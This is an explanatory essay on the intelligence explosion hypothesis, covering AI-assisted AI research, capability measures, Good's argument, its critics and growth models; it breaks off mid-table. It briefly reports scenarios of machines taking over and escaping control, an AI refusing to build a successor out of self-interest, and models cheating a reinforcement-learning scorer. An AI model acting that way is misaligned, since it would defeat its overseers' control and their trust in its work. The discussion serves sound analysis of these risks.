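# The intelligence explosion hypothesis and the line between AI as tool and AI as autonomous creator

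## The question, and how AI systems are built today

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine capability, in which machines design better machines. I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker, made the classic case for the idea in 1965, arguing that a machine cleverer than any human could design one cleverer still. By 2026 AI companies were using their own models for much of the work of making new ones, and the idea had reached policy papers. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which appeared in September 2026 with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic among its many authors, warns that years of AI progress could happen in months or less. It argues that only thousands of people now do frontier research, but a company can run many copies of an AI system at once, which might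 add the equivalent of millions more researchers.

Public discussion often combines two separate claims. The explosion claim is that once machines design better machines, each generation will speed up the development of the next until AI far surpasses human intelligence. The threshold claim is that this process starts when AI changes in nature, from tool to creator. Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X (Google's laboratory for experimental projects), is among the best-known speakers who link the two. But a person can hold either claim without the other. The feedback might build up gradually as AI takes on more of the work, with no threshold. It is also possible that AI will fully become a creator and each improvement will still be harder to make than the last.

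A tool is a system whose output serves a purpose that a person sets and directs. "Creator" is the slippery word, and people use it in at least three ways:

- An originator produces ideas that nobody had before.
- A self-directing agent decides what to do next without a person's instructions at each step.
- A builder of successors designs and trains the AI systems that come after it.

Originality and autonomy can easily occur separately in AI systems. A program can find a new proof of a theorem that a person chose, and an agent can work for hours on a routine task. Which of the two matters for the pace of AI progress depends on how companies build AI systems and which parts of that work delay the rest.

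### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It consists of a set of numbers, often hundreds of billions or more, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. A training program starts with random numbers and adjusts them in tiny steps to improve the outputs.

This takes compute, the computing power that a company uses to train models, run them and test ideas about them. Compute comes from specialised chips in large data centres. There is never enough of it, and a chip running one experiment cannot run another at the same time.

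Pretraining comes first. The developers collect a vast body of text and code, and a program cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program scores the result with a quantity called the loss:

loss = −log p(the token that actually came next)

A high probability for the right token gives a low loss. The program averages the loss over many positions, works out which way to nudge each number in the model to lower that average, nudges them all, and moves on to the next batch. A large run does this for weeks or months, over trillions of tokens. Predicting text well requires a lot of knowledge about what the text describes, so a pretrained model has learned languages, programming and much of science. It is still awkward to use because it only continues documents.

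The developers therefore train it further, usually on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring program (or another model) grades the attempts, and the training program makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For example, if the model writes sixteen fixes for a bug and three pass the project's tests, training makes it more likely to produce fixes like those three.

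Reinforcement learning works best where a machine can check the answer. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that developers of all major general-purpose models were using it to improve reasoning. They found striking gains in domains with easily verified answers, achieved largely without larger training runs. This is relevant to the intelligence explosion hypothesis because developers can adopt a better method without building a new data centre.

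Before starting a large training run, AI companies try ideas on small models, where a mistake wastes only hours, and extrapolate from the results. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, a 2025 article on automated AI research, described much of the daily work as painstaking: adjusting settings, running thousands of tests, comparing outputs, and getting more performance out of the same hardware. Results from small tests can mislead. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, includes a project in which AI agents did very well on a research problem in a small test, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

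Developers evaluate a model after training it, though they also test it during training. They run it on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a score), probe it for dangerous abilities and sometimes invite outside testers. They then release it to customers. The company's own staff may have had access for some time by then. Anthropic's chart of its code output, for example, marks internal access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from the model's release. A new model can therefore start helping to develop its successor before customers can use it.

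All of this together is AI research in the broad sense, and it mixes thinking with waiting for machines:

| Step | Thinking | Waiting for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing ideas | Deciding which questions deserve an experiment | Almost none |
| Small experiments | Designing the test, writing the code, interpreting the result | Hours to days per run |
| Preparing data and tasks | Deciding what to include, writing tasks and scoring rules | Filtering text, generating examples |
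| Pretraining | Fixing the recipe, diagnosing failures during the run | Weeks to months |
| Reinforcement learning | Designing rewards, spotting attempts that cheat the scorer | Generating and grading huge numbers of attempts |
| Evaluation | Choosing tests, judging what the scores mean | Running the tests, some of them long |
| Release | Setting safeguards, deciding whether to go ahead | Little, apart from preparing the service |

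The right-hand column limits how much faster thinking can speed up development. Suppose a company needs ten months to get from one model to the next, with six months spent on thinking and four on machine time that cannot overlap with it. Even an AI that did all the thinking instantly would only cut the ten months to four, a 2.5-fold speed-up. Real projects overlap far more than this, and AI can also reduce the waiting, for instance by rewriting training code to run faster on the same chips. The example therefore doesn't refute the explosion claim, but it shows that the possible speed-up depends on how the work is split between the two columns.

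Human thinking can also cause delays. As Claude produced more code, Anthropic found that human review had become a new bottleneck.

### AI agents

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. It uses the same kind of model that answers questions in a chat window. The main differences are that an ordinary program runs the model in a loop and that the model is trained to work well in one. The program supplies a goal and a list of tools, such as a web search or a command line. When the model's output contains a command, the program executes it, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. The loop continues until the output indicates that the task is finished or the agent reaches a limit on time or money.

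Anthropic describes a case from its own operations in which a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to fix the problem, giving it little more than some text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging option that triggered the crash, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when it would normally take two to three days. The definition of a tool half fits this case, because the engineer set the purpose but Claude did most of the directing.

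Agents can also start other agents and give them work. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Each agent uses compute, so the available compute limits how many can run at once.

### Who does the work in 2026

At some companies AI now writes most of the code. Anthropic attributes to Claude more than 80% of the code it merged (accepted into its shared codebase) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure only quantity. Transformer cites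 an older figure from Google, which said in 2024 that AI generated over 25% of its new code. The two companies' figures are hard to compare because there is no common way of counting.

People still decide what the code is for. Anthropic compares the situation to a career, in which a junior employee carries out a task someone else specified, an experienced one receives a goal and works out the method, and the most senior decide which problems deserve attention. The company says Claude can now work out the method itself but still has large gaps in choosing goals. Mint reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research work, which means that it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, and that it works fully autonomously in none of the areas the company measured. These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, but *How is Anthropic using AI to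 speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports a similar finding from outside the company. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, studied Anthropic's research until late October 2026 and found that AI served mostly as an assistant.

### Two measures of capability

To tell whether AI progress is speeding up, researchers need a scale that stays useful as models improve. Single benchmarks don't stay useful for long, because models soon score close to 100% and the test can't be used to tell them apart.

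The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, puts 41 benchmarks on one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

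C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A rise in capability from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score on ARC-AGI from 25% to 72%, but on WeirdML only from 39% to 59%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using the benchmarks that different models have in common. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

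*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using the framework to detect sudden accelerations, including the kind that might come from automated AI research. But the index uses only benchmark scores, so it could show an acceleration without showing its cause. It also misses anything that no benchmark tests, which probably includes much of research taste, the skill of judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

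The index's units are also hard to interpret. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ because modelling assumptions determine the size of its intervals. Ten points near the top may not represent the same amount of capability as ten points lower down. "Progress has doubled" therefore means that the index is rising by twice as many points per year. This is informative, but less solid than a doubling of speed in kilometres per hour.

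Anthropic has its own version, AECI, which uses the same method with internal benchmarks added. According to notes by hugobowne in *Epoch AI*, AECI is based on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks are internal, and AECI has so few links to the public data that its scores are not directly comparable with ECI scores. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI trends, could get no clear explanation of the difference. His best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that AECI contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics drives more of the ECI at the top end. METR, which relied on AECI in its study of Anthropic, cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). This caution deserves some weight because reinforcement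 learning also works best on tasks that are easy to check.

METR's time horizon measures capability in human working time. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each task in a set, mostly software tasks, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate against task length, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%. A horizon of twelve hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person twelve hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

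A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. When METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, the model had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability but only 27 minutes at 80%, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised would care more about the shorter figure. Anthropic estimates that the horizon doubles roughly every four months, compared with every seven in the earlier trend, and notes that the trendline looks much the same at 80% reliability.

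The time horizon doesn't cover most work outside software, or much of what makes long software projects hard. Real research involves colleagues, unclear goals and results that no program can grade. METR's tasks are also too short to measure very long horizons. When METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, it could say only that the horizon was "at least" 16 hours, near the upper end of what its tasks could measure. Testing whether the trend continues beyond that point requires longer tasks, and people have to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes a human.

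## Good's 1965 argument, premise by premise

Good described the explosion more than once before he wrote the version that people quote. One earlier description appears near the end of *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), an IBM research report on the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. Good wrote that once somebody had designed a machine that was "good enough", people could set it to work designing an even better one, and an "explosion" would clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. Whether this led to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

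In the same report, Good guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came close to a "critical size". He thought the world would then go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. Useful but limited AI later existed for years, which counts against this guess.

Three years later Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, outlined the steps. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with the latent intelligence of a baby. A little more money would buy "the baby Newton and better". People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. By "explosive" he meant far faster than ever before in any science, but not infinitely fast.

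The famous version of the argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which opens with a sentence that most later writers leave out: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good thought such machines would cause social problems but might also solve them, along with the problems already caused by "microbes and men".

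Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good thinks an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

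Writers often cut this last condition too. The condition is odd because Good expected people to have to ask the machine how to control it, which only helps if the machine answers honestly.

Good seems to have become much gloomier later. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the film-maker James Barrat quotes a biographical note that Good wrote about himself in 1998, when he received an award from the IEEE Computer Society. In it, Good suspects that "extinction" should replace "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper. He thinks international competition makes it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he calls people lemmings. He still expected machines to become powerful enough to take over, but he had changed his mind about the outcome. The evidence for this change is thin, since it comes from one writer's account of an unpublished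 document, which he got from Good's long-time assistant, but Barrat does quote Good directly.

### The premises, stated and unstated

Good's paragraph is only a few sentences long, and it relies on several things that he didn't write down:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
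4. (Unstated) The design step repeats: the better machine can design one that is better still, and so on.
5. (Unstated) Each step is large enough for the gains to add up, quickly, to something far beyond human intelligence.
6. (Unstated) Nothing else runs short, whether compute, data, money, time or the willingness to continue.
7. An intelligence explosion therefore follows, and it leaves human intelligence far behind.

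In the paragraph, Good treats the first premise as a supposition. Elsewhere he predicted when the machine would be built, and he was wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in a passage that Vernor Vinge later quoted, he wrote that it would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century. These errors don't affect the rest of the argument, which is about what would happen if somebody did build the machine.

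The third premise follows almost by definition. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explains why the process would repeat. A machine that designs machines better than people do can design one more intelligent than the best that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each later machine, as long as greater intelligence makes for a better designer and something more intelligent can still be built. This shows that each machine can be more intelligent than the last, but not whether the increases would be large and fast enough to count as an explosion.

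### A machine better than everyone at everything

In Good's argument, the intelligence explosion begins with an ultraintelligent machine, which must far surpass the best mathematician at mathematics, the best chip designer at designing chips, and the best human at every other intellectual activity. An AI system could stop being a tool long before it met that standard. A program that finds a new proof is an originator even if it can do nothing else. An agent that works overnight without supervision directs its own work, even if a good engineer might have done every step better. Good's argument gives no reason to expect an explosion from either system.

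Good sets the bar higher than his argument requires. The only intellectual activity that matters to the argument is designing machines, so a machine that excelled at designing AI would be enough, even if it wrote bad poetry. Later writers have accordingly set the bar lower. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore (2011) sets it at a human-level AI that understands its own design and is good enough to work in an AI research laboratory. A machine that could only do general household work wouldn't count, because the pace of AI research would still depend on human thinking. Chalmers allows that the process might start with a system below human level if it could improve itself or design a better one, though he doubts that such systems exist.

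All these triggers are levels of ability at designing AI, and none requires the machine to choose its own purposes. Good hoped the machine would stay docile throughout the explosion. People would then still set its purpose, so Good's best outcome is an explosion carried out by tools.

Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought this hope was unrealistic. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he writes that Good's machine would no more be humankind's "tool" than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. For Vinge, the machine stops being a tool because it has become far more intelligent than people. The threshold claim, that an explosion starts when AI turns from tool into creator, therefore reverses cause and effect.

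### Vinge's singularity

Vinge introduced the word "singularity" in a 1983 article, and his 1993 essay and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book spread it. People now often use it as another name for an intelligence explosion. Vinge meant a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and he expected the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to bring it about. He listed four ways this could happen:

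- Computers become superhumanly intelligent.
- Large networks, together with their users, do so.
- People become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

The last route doesn't require a machine that designs machines. An intelligence explosion is a process in which each generation builds the next. Vinge's singularity is a limit on what people can foresee, and it follows from superhuman intelligence of any origin. But he expected the two to happen together, since he saw no reason why superhuman entities wouldn't create still more intelligent ones, and do so faster.

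Others use the word for a general speed-up of the economy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns against this confusion in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). His example is a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which companies run software copies of scanned human brains and the world economy doubles in a matter of months. Nothing in the model is smarter than a human, so this growth isn't an intelligence explosion.

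### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers makes Good's argument more exact by separating three levels. "AI", in his usage, is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
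3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the timetable is far looser than in most popular versions. Each line also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers does not count everything that could prevent an explosion as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be true by definition. If improvements become too hard to find, for example, his third line is false and no defeater is involved.

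Chalmers defends the first line mainly by arguing that people will eventually be able to simulate a brain, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it too.

The second line depends on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligence that people can easily improve to get more intelligence. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level minds but isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into software isn't clearly extendible either, because a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's frontier models come from machine learning, so this step looks safer now than it did in 2010.

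The third line contains most of the difficulty. Chalmers calls the crucial assumption the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, and suppose AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence. The number of generations needed is then

log(100) / log(1.1) ≈ 48.3

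so the forty-ninth generation gets there. The thesis therefore doesn't have to hold forever. It has to hold for about fifty generations, and only for some class of systems that people know how to start.

Some critics deny that intelligence is a single, measurable thing. Chalmers answers with a version of the argument that doesn't depend on the term. Let G be any ability such that a system with more of it can build systems with more still. Programming ability is a plausible candidate. Let H be an ability that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If enough G always brings more H, an explosion in G brings an explosion in H. But whether G and H are linked this way is an empirical question, and if the link is weak, programming skill might explode while wisdom or political judgement lagged far behind.

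### Improvement without an explosion

It is easy to suppose that endless improvement must lead to an explosion, but it need not. Give the first machine a capability of 1. It designs a successor that is better by 1/2, the successor designs one that is better by another 1/4, the next gain is 1/8, and so on. After n generations the capability is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... + 1/2ⁿ = 2 − 1/2ⁿ

Every machine is better than the one that designed it, and the process never stops. Yet no machine ever reaches 2. The table sets this beside a process in which every generation improves on the last by 50%:

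| Generation | Each gain is half the last | Each generation gains 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 3.375 |
| 5 | 1.969 | 7.594 |
| 10 | 1.999 | 57.665 |

The two processes start with the same step, so nobody could tell them apart after one generation. Chalmers describes a similar case, in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains compound but level off at a total of about 21%.

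Gains can also shrink while their total grows without limit. If the gains are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, the total takes more than 33,000 generations to reach 10. That is not an explosion either, unless the generations become extremely short.

Generation time (the time from one system to the improved one it helps make) can also shrink, and then the same kind of sum favours an explosion. Suppose AI systems design processors, every two years of their work doubles processing speed, and the faster processors make the designers think faster. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, then three. These times add up to four years, so an unlimited number of generations would fit into that period. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and notes that physical limits would eventually stop it. It would make machines faster but not necessarily cleverer, and an intelligence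 explosion could happen without it.

### Objections to premise 1: such a machine is impossible

Some philosophers deny that a machine could match human thought. John Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that people are more sophisticated than any machine, and Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose held that no computer program can reproduce human thinking. Chalmers replies that Good's argument doesn't require a conventional computer. If the brain works by some other physical process, engineers could build machines that use that process. John Searle objects instead that a machine might behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers answers by defining intelligence through behaviour, since a machine that only seemed to design better machines would still produce them.

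### Objections to premises 2 and 3: no single mind designs machines

Good compares his machine with individual people, "any man however clever". François Chollet, an AI researcher, objected in 2017 that civilisations, rather than single minds, design machines. An AI could be cleverer than every individual and still contribute little compared with the thousands of people, the tools and the accumulated knowledge behind the next model. Yudkowsky describes a similar position, which he attributes roughly to Hanson. On this view, one AI is tiny compared with an economy of more than seven billion people, so the world economy will drive AI progress for some time, and growth will speed up gradually.

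The usual reply is that the AI need not be a single system. Yudkowsky writes of "agencies" to include well-coordinated groups of agents. Good had the same thought in 1962. He wrote that machines could exchange information much faster than a human committee, whose members have to talk, and that with tight enough links it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". Developers can run as many copies of a trained model as their chips can handle, and Anthropic already runs tens of thousands of agents at once.

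This reply answers the numerical part of the objection. It also changes the argument, since a large group of AI systems might speed up AI research even if none of them is ultraintelligent. Copies of one model probably share many blind spots, though, so a million of them may contribute much less than a million different people. Running them also takes compute, so the reply depends heavily on the premise that nothing else runs short.

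### Objections to premise 4: the steps run out

There may be a ceiling on intelligence, as Good himself recognised. He suggested that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, in the way that companies and countries can be too large. He thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling, but if machines did hit one, he saw the main hope of an explosive development in specially bred human geniuses, who might then find a way past it.

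Chalmers accepts that physics must set some limit on intelligence but sees little reason to place it near the human level, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the highest intelligence possible. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that machines can't become much more intelligent than people, but it leaves open how hard it would be to reach those higher levels.

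### Objections to premise 5: the steps are too small

Good offered little support for large steps. The closest his 1965 paper comes is a remark about cost. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied, without giving evidence, that if anyone could build such a machine, it seemed "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence.

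Yudkowsky tried to make the issue quantitative. His main quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much more intelligence an AI gets when it uses the intelligence it has to improve itself. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started up in Chicago in 1942. Neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies out if it leads to fewer than one. In Chicago the average was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same average if some of the neutrons hadn't come out late. The example shows how much growth depends on small differences in returns and on the time between generations, though Yudkowsky doesn't claim that intelligence behaves like uranium.

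He describes three possible outcomes. In a "fizzle", each improvement requires exponentially more work than the last, so w units of work yield a gain of only log(w). Using the natural logarithm, 1,000 units of work yield 6.908. Adding that gain to the work and trying again yields 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. In "combustion", returns are just high enough to keep growth going, as in the world economy. In an "explosion", returns are much higher.

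Yudkowsky himself argues for the explosion. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become drastically harder to find. People have also made all their discoveries without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make equivalent changes to itself, so it should improve faster than humans ever have.

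The second point shows only that an AI could reinvest in a way that people can't, and the size of the return is unknown. The evolutionary point, which Yudkowsky calls "incredibly oversimplified", is weaker because it covers only evolution up to human intelligence, while the dispute is about what comes after.

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Sebastian Benthall (2015) asks what happens if improvement gets harder as the machine gets smarter. Suppose a machine twice as intelligent puts twice as much effort into improving itself. If the difficulty stays the same, growth is exponential. If the difficulty also doubles, it cancels out the extra effort, and intelligence rises at a steady pace with no explosion. Benthall thinks this is plausible because a machine would find the easy improvements first. He doesn't measure how fast the difficulty rises, and he says the argument isn't decisive.

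In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad cites evidence from other fields that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad also warns against extending a growth curve into the future, because under a well-known model from 1960 the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

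Thorstad especially criticizes Chalmers's support for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had argued that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad makes two criticisms of this argument, and both seem right. First, it relies on one example from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Second, it confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

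Semiconductor chips kept improving throughout the years these figures cover, however, because companies put in far more people and money. In an intelligence explosion, the research would produce new researchers, so their number and skill could grow as the problems get harder. Thorstad acknowledges that several models that favour an explosion already include falling research productivity. The outcome depends on whether the research effort or the difficulty grows faster.

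Thorstad also cites work on chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, where exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. This counts against Good's guess about doubling the cost. But the result depends partly on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, and linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in odds. Chalmers had noted that a change of scale can make the argument succeed or fail. Thorstad's conclusion still holds, because he claims only that an explosion is badly under-supported, not that it is physically impossible.

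### Objections to premise 6: something else runs short

A machine that only rewrites its own code may soon run out of things to improve. Benthall uses prediction as his example. A system can make its calculations more accurate until they are exact, and faster until they reach the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to choose better starting assumptions without evidence from outside. To keep improving, it needs new hardware and new data.

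This objection is strong against the idea of a program becoming superintelligent in isolation. It is weaker against an AI company, which constantly buys chips, collects data and runs experiments, and can use AI to help with each. But some of that work may be hard to speed up. Loosemore compares it to pregnancy, which nine women can't complete in a month. He suggests that a cleverer experimenter might replace a slow experiment with several quick ones, but admits that nobody can know in advance how often this would work. Thorstad's argument requires only one step that stays slow. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster.

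People or machines might also be unwilling to build a better machine. Good mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He thought the machine could avoid this problem by gradually improving itself with new equipment. Chalmers takes the problem more seriously and considers motivation the most likely thing to prevent an explosion. People might decide not to build AI+, or might ban it, and an AI+ might conclude that creating a successor was against its own interests. A supporter can reply that an explosion needs only one AI+ that strongly wants to create greater ones. Chalmers agrees that one might be enough if it came first, but if others already existed, they might stop it.

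## When a feedback loop becomes an explosion

Good assumed that one improvement would lead quickly to the next. Whether the improvements add up to an explosion depends on how much each gain in capability speeds up further gains. Researchers usually express this in a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the capability of AI systems, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves. The constant k sets the general pace. The exponent r, called the returns parameter, determines how strongly current capability affects the rate of improvement. If A doubles, that rate is multiplied by 2^r.

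- When r is below 1, doubling capability less than doubles the rate of improvement. Capability still rises, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.
- When r equals 1, doubling capability exactly doubles the rate, and every doubling takes the same time. This is exponential growth.
- When r is above 1, doubling capability more than doubles the rate, so the doublings get shorter and shorter.

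Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. The next has twice as far to go at 2^r times the speed, so it takes 2^(1−r) times as long, and the same factor applies to every later doubling. The table gives the times in months:

| Doubling | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 17 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| Fourth | 34 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 48 | 12 | 3 |
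| Total for ten doublings | 898 | 120 | 40 |

With r = 1.5, the times shrink so fast that even an endless series of them has a finite total:

12 / (1 − 2^(−0.5)) ≈ 41 months

At the end of those 41 months, A would be infinite. Mathematicians call this a singularity, using the word in a much narrower sense than Vinge did. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that he isn't sure anyone in the field expects infinite capability in practice. He takes a singularity in a model as a sign that the model must stop matching reality at some earlier point. The model could still describe the growth well until then, just as an exponential curve describes a growing population until food or space runs out.

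An r above 1 doesn't mean that anything dramatic will happen soon. With r = 1.1 and the same first doubling, the singularity is about 15 years away. The second doubling takes 11.2 months, compared with 12.9 months if r is 0.9. Anyone with only rough measurements of capability would struggle to tell these two cases apart, although one ends in a singularity and the other keeps slowing down.

### Where r comes from

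Most recent work on r starts from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers produce only 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as much progress. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find, as Thorstad's figures on drugs and semiconductors illustrate.

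If the number of researchers stays the same, r is 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress slows. In Jones's account, technology has still grown exponentially because the population grew, and the number of researchers grew with it.

AI offers a much faster way to add researchers. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and let A stand for their efficiency, meaning how much research labour they supply per unit of compute. With an amount of compute C, the total labour is L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

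dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With fixed compute, this has the same form as the equation at the start, and

r = 1 + λ − β

r exceeds 1 only if λ exceeds β. A 1% gain in efficiency adds 1% to the AI workforce, which raises the growth rate by λ%. The same gain uses up some of the easier ideas, which lowers the growth rate by β%. For example, if λ is 0.6, r is 1.2 when β is 0.4 but 0.8 when β is 0.8.

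Compute isn't fixed in reality, but this case is a good place to start because, as GovAI points out, a company can use better software in its research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Researchers at Forethought call an explosion on fixed hardware a software intelligence explosion, where software includes algorithms, training data, and the programs that turn a model into an agent. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that one is plausible once AI can do the whole job of AI research.

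The derivation makes two large assumptions: that human researchers play no role, although people still do part of the work, and that AI systems become more numerous but not more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### What the estimates show

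Nobody can easily measure λ and β separately, but their ratio is easier to estimate. When efficiency and research labour both grow at steady rates, the two effects in Jones's equation must balance:

λ × (growth rate of labour) = β × (growth rate of efficiency)

The ratio λ/β, which this section calls the returns ratio, therefore equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. Many papers call this ratio r as well, although it differs from the exponent. The ratio is above 1 exactly when the exponent is.

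The most recent estimate comes from Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The paper uses annual logarithmic growth rates of 0.92 for efficiency and 0.86 for research staff, so efficiency multiplies by about 2.5 a year and staff by about 2.4. The returns ratio is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, only just above the threshold, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

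He compares it with earlier estimates, including one by Ege Erdil and colleagues based on computer chess and two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Another, from Davidson and Houlden (2025) in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also adjusts for limited compute and for AI becoming smarter.

| Source of the estimate | Central value | Range |
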